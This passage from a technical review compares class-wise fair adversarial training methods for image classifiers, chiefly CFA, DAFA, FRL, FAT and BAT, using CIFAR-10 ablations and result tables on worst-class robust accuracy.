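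The third part of CFA changes how it averages the network's weights across epochs. Ordinary weight averaging includes every epoch, but CFA leaves out any epoch in which robust accuracy on the worst class falls below 20%. It measures this accuracy on 100 held-out images per class, so a network whose true worst-class robust accuracy is 24% would fail about one check in seven by chance.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, with the change from the same method without any part of CFA.

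| Training | Average | Worst class | Change in average | Change in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, class radii | 47.6 | 22.8 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| FAT, class radii | 46.8 | 18.9 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| TRADES, class radii | 48.4 | 22.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| TRADES, class β | 48.9 | 23.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| TRADES, class radii and β | 49.2 | 23.8 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Standard AT, full CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 | +3.4 | +4.3 |
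| TRADES, full CFA | 50.1 | 26.5 | +1.8 | +4.8 |

Most of full CFA's gain in average robustness comes from weight averaging, which anyone can add to the older methods. When standard AT and TRADES use ordinary weight averaging, full CFA beats them by only about half a point in average robustness. On the worst class, it beats standard AT by 3.1 points and TRADES by 2.3. CFA lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points for standard AT, 1.9 for TRADES and 2.5 for FAT. With FAT, it also lowers worst-class clean accuracy by 4.5 points, which removes FAT's main advantage.

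Lee and colleagues later added the parts of CFA to TRADES one at a time and tested them with adaptive auto attack. Worst-class accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.6% with the class-wise radii and β, to 23.2% with ordinary weight averaging, and to 27.6% when the filter, which chooses the epochs to average, replaced ordinary averaging. The filter therefore accounted for more than half of the total gain. In the ablation by Wei and colleagues, it added only 0.9 to 1.8 points over ordinary averaging.

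### DAFA: shifting strength between similar classes

Neither method adjusts for which classes a hard class competes with. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that this matters, since the easy classes evidently do little to lower accuracy on the hard ones. When they trained a network by standard AT without automobile, frog, ship and truck, four of the easiest classes, the worst remaining class scored 19.5% under PGD-20, compared with 18.8% when all ten classes were present. When they removed bird, cat, deer and dog instead, the worst remaining class scored 50.7%.

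Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), the method of Lee and colleagues, therefore strengthens training on a hard class mainly at the expense of the easier classes that resemble it. It gives each class a weight W:

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} T_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \begin{cases} +\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j) & \text{if class } i \text{ is harder than class } j \\ -\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i) & \text{if class } i \text{ is easier than class } j \end{cases}$$

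Here p_i is the average probability the model gives to the class in brackets on attacked training images of class i. The class with the lower average probability for its own label is the harder of the two.

For simplicity, this example counts only the exchanges among cat, dog and ship, three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and sets λ to 1. Suppose the model gives attacked cats probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.05 for ship. It gives attacked dogs 0.45 for dog and 0.04 for ship, and attacked ships 0.70 for ship. The rest of the probability is spread over the other classes. A weight of 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 then moves from dog to cat, but only 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 moves from ship to cat. Another 0.028 moves from ship to dog. The table shows the result.

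| Class | Weight | Radius at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.170 | 9.4/255 |
| Dog | 0.893 | 7.1/255 |
| Ship | 0.937 | 7.5/255 |

The dog class ends with the smallest radius, although ship is easier. CFA would also give dog a smaller radius than ship, but it would give cat the smallest.

DAFA computes the weights once, after 70 of 110 epochs, and uses them twice in the TRADES loss:

$$W_y\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\, W_y \epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

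The weight multiplies the loss on the unaltered image and the radius of the attack, but not the KL penalty. Like Wei and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that a larger penalty for the worst class reduced clean accuracy without making that class more robust.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy under adaptive auto attack from 21.3% to 30.5%. Average robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.1%, and average clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.6%. Using only DAFA's loss weights raised worst-class accuracy to 28.1%, and using only its radii raised it to 23.6%. The order was the same on WRN-28, where worst-class accuracy was 26.2% with TRADES, 28.8% with only the radii, 30.3% with only the loss weights and 34.2% with both.

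Raising the reweighting strength λ from 1 to 1.5 increased the worst class's accuracy to 32.0%, but raising λ to 2 brought that accuracy back down to 29.3%. Average clean and robust accuracy fell at both steps.

### Why opposite changes to the radius can both help

With only two classes, theory supports giving the harder class the larger radius, as FRL does. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the hard class has 64.8% robust accuracy when both classes train at a radius of 1. Training the hard class at 1.2 and the easy class at 0.8 raises that to 68.5%, because the decision boundary moves away from the hard class. Swapping the two radii lowers it to 61.1%. Lee and colleagues also found that whichever class had the larger radius did better in networks trained to separate only birds from cats, with both TRADES and standard AT.

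With ten classes, the result depended on the loss. The table compares worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after changing only the radii. The CFA rows use AutoAttack and the DAFA rows use adaptive auto attack, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Loss | Radius for hard classes | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | Smaller | CFA | 20.1 | 22.8 |
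| Standard AT | Larger | DAFA | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| TRADES | Smaller | CFA | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| TRADES | Larger | DAFA | 21.3 | 23.6 |

In standard AT, a smaller radius helps the hard classes and a larger one harms them. In TRADES, a larger radius helps them and a smaller one makes little difference. This resolves much of the conflict between FRL and CFA, since FRL uses the TRADES loss and CFA's radii help most in standard AT.

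Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to standard AT never training on unaltered images. If the attack moves every training image of a cat far from its starting point, nothing in the loss keeps the region around the unaltered cat in the cat class, and the model can assign that region to one of the nine other classes. The clean accuracies fit this account, since larger radii for hard classes lowered worst-class clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9% in standard AT but left it almost unchanged in TRADES.

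They also tested the idea by training on random points between each image and its attacked version, so that the model learned the whole path. With this training, larger radii for hard classes raised worst-class robust accuracy by about two points instead of lowering it. Average robust accuracy in that experiment was only 42%, well below that of standard AT, so the networks are not closely comparable.

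FAT is still hard to explain, because it also trains with the standard loss and so should benefit from weaker attacks on hard classes. One possible reason is that FAT with τ = 0 may leave an image unaltered, while CFA attacks every image of a hard class with the full number of steps, at only a somewhat smaller radius. The experiment with eight radii makes this explanation reasonable, because hard classes did best near 8/255. A small reduction from there should do them little harm, unlike a drastic one.

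The ablation of λ offers only weak support, however. Wei and colleagues added the rule to standard AT with values of λ from 0.3 to 0.7. Every value beat standard AT alone on average and on the worst class, and 0.5 did best. At 0.3 the floor is only 2.4/255, but the hard class in the invented example would settle at 5.7/255 because the rule is self-correcting, so the exact floor matters little within this range. Showing what happens without a floor would require a value near zero, which they did not try.

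The same ablation raises doubts about whether the hard classes need weaker attacks. At λ = 0.7, the invented hard class would train at 8/255 and easier classes would train at larger radii. If CFA still helps at this setting, some of the gain may come from stronger attacks on the easy classes. The rise in average robust accuracy fits this explanation, but under the two-class theory, attacking an easy class harder should hurt its hard neighbour. No published ablation enlarges the radius for the easy classes alone.

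Wei and colleagues also note that class averages are stable. CFA measures t on 4,900 training images per class, so chance moves the radius by less than 0.1/255. FAT, by contrast, may stop the attack on an image after two steps in one epoch and let it run for ten in the next. This difference could matter, but nobody has tested it by applying the same rule to images and then to classes. The results from Wei and colleagues show a benefit from stability only in the final network, where leaving out poor epochs helped standard AT, TRADES and FAT.

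FRL's gain may come partly from less robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues suggest that its larger radii mainly limit the loss of robustness late in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.3 points for FRL, 3.2 for TRADES and 5.0 for TRADES with CFA. At the last checkpoint, FRL was highest at 23.1%, compared with 21.5% for TRADES with CFA. But FRL was already 3.7 points ahead of TRADES at the best checkpoint, so less overfitting cannot explain the whole gain. FRL also fine-tunes an existing network on a different schedule, so its last checkpoint is hard to compare with the others.

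The ablations support CFA's filter and extra weight on the hard classes, especially on their unaltered images, more strongly than any choice of radius. In standard AT, DAFA's loss weights alone raised worst-class accuracy from 18.3% to 25.5%, and adding its larger radii lowered it to 21.8%. With TRADES, CFA's class-wise β improved worst-class accuracy more than its radii did. FRL also gives more weight to classes with high clean error.

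FAT also trains on more unaltered images of hard classes, but it uses them in place of attacked ones. DAFA and CFA with TRADES give the unaltered images more weight and still attack every image. This difference and the floor are probably why FAT's worst class loses robustness, though no experiment has isolated either cause.

### BAT and the classes that attacks lead to

Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) adds a term meant to balance the classes to the boundary training described earlier. Sun and colleagues noticed that attacks lead to some wrong classes far more often than to others, and that the classes that attract the most attacked images tend to be the least robust. BAT therefore adds a penalty:

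$$\alpha\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x_{\text{last}})) + \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x_{\text{first}}))\big]$$

U gives every class the same probability. The two inputs are the last correctly classified version of the image and the first misclassified one. The penalty is lowest when the model gives all classes equal probability on both inputs, so it discourages the model from favouring any particular wrong class near the decision boundary.

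Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, BAT reached 55.5% accuracy on average and 29.7% on the worst class, compared with 52.6% and 26.2% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher. Without the penalty, its worst-class accuracy was no higher than that of TRADES. Keeping the penalty but replacing the two boundary versions in the main loss with unaltered and fully attacked images lowered worst-class accuracy to 22.3%.

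Under adaptive auto attack the ranking reversed. Lee and colleagues found that BAT had 45.9% accuracy on average and 17.8% on the worst class, while TRADES, trained on the same schedule, had 49.5% and 20.9%. Their BAT networks matched the original clean accuracies to within 0.1 points, so a faulty reproduction is unlikely. The penalty pushes probabilities towards equality, much as label smoothing does, and may weaken PGD in the same way.

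Under the stronger attack, BAT shows the same pattern as FAT, with worst-class clean accuracy 7.8 points higher than TRADES and worst-class robust accuracy 3.1 points lower. BAT therefore no longer suggests, as its PGD-20 results did, that attacks can stop at the boundary without harming a hard class.

FAIR-TAT and TRIX, two methods from 2025, change the target of the training attack. Standard AT uses untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class, so they tend to make it mistake cats for dogs. A targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class and is usually weaker, because the chosen class may be a distant one. FAIR-TAT trains with targeted attacks to spread the errors over more classes. TRIX uses them only for the easy classes and keeps untargeted attacks for the hard ones, so, like FRL, it gives the hard classes the stronger attack. The comparisons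 by Wei and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues predate both methods.

### Weights, labels and the price of each gain

Other methods do not change the attack. WAT (Li and Liu, 2023) measures the model's performance on each class using held-out images and raises the loss weight of the classes that do badly. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* introduces FAAL, which adds a third level to the usual min-max problem to find the mix of classes on which the model does worst, then trains on that mix. Its stated advantage is speed, since two epochs of fine-tuning can make an unfair robust model fairer, reportedly without lowering overall clean or robust accuracy. Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), in its 2025 version, trains a student network on a teacher's probabilities, which it makes sharper for hard classes and softer for easy ones.

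The next table shows what five of the methods gained and lost on CIFAR-10 in tests by Lee and colleagues. Each row gives a method's change, in percentage points, from TRADES trained with the same schedule. Robust accuracy is measured under adaptive auto attack.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | +1.1 | +6.7 | −4.1 | +5.3 |
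| CFA | −4.3 | −2.0 | +1.9 | +7.2 |
| BAT | +3.7 | +7.8 | −3.6 | −3.1 |
| WAT | −1.3 | +5.0 | −2.6 | +7.0 |
| DAFA | −0.4 | +2.2 | −0.8 | +9.2 |

FRL, WAT and CFA all make the worst class more robust, but FRL and WAT lower average robustness, while CFA lowers clean accuracy. CFA's row also includes the benefit of weight averaging. Compared with TRADES with ordinary averaging, CFA gains 5.5 points on the worst class and 0.2 points on average. DAFA has the best balance, though these results come from the DAFA paper, which uses the FRL result with the highest worst-class accuracy, a choice that if anything favours FRL.

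The gains are much less certain on other data. On STL-10, TRADES had 7.7% robust accuracy on the worst class. FRL and CFA came within about 0.2 points of that, WAT and BAT did worse, and DAFA reached 10.7%. WAT also lost 8.2 points of average clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised the worst class from 1.3% to 2.3%, a difference of one test image.
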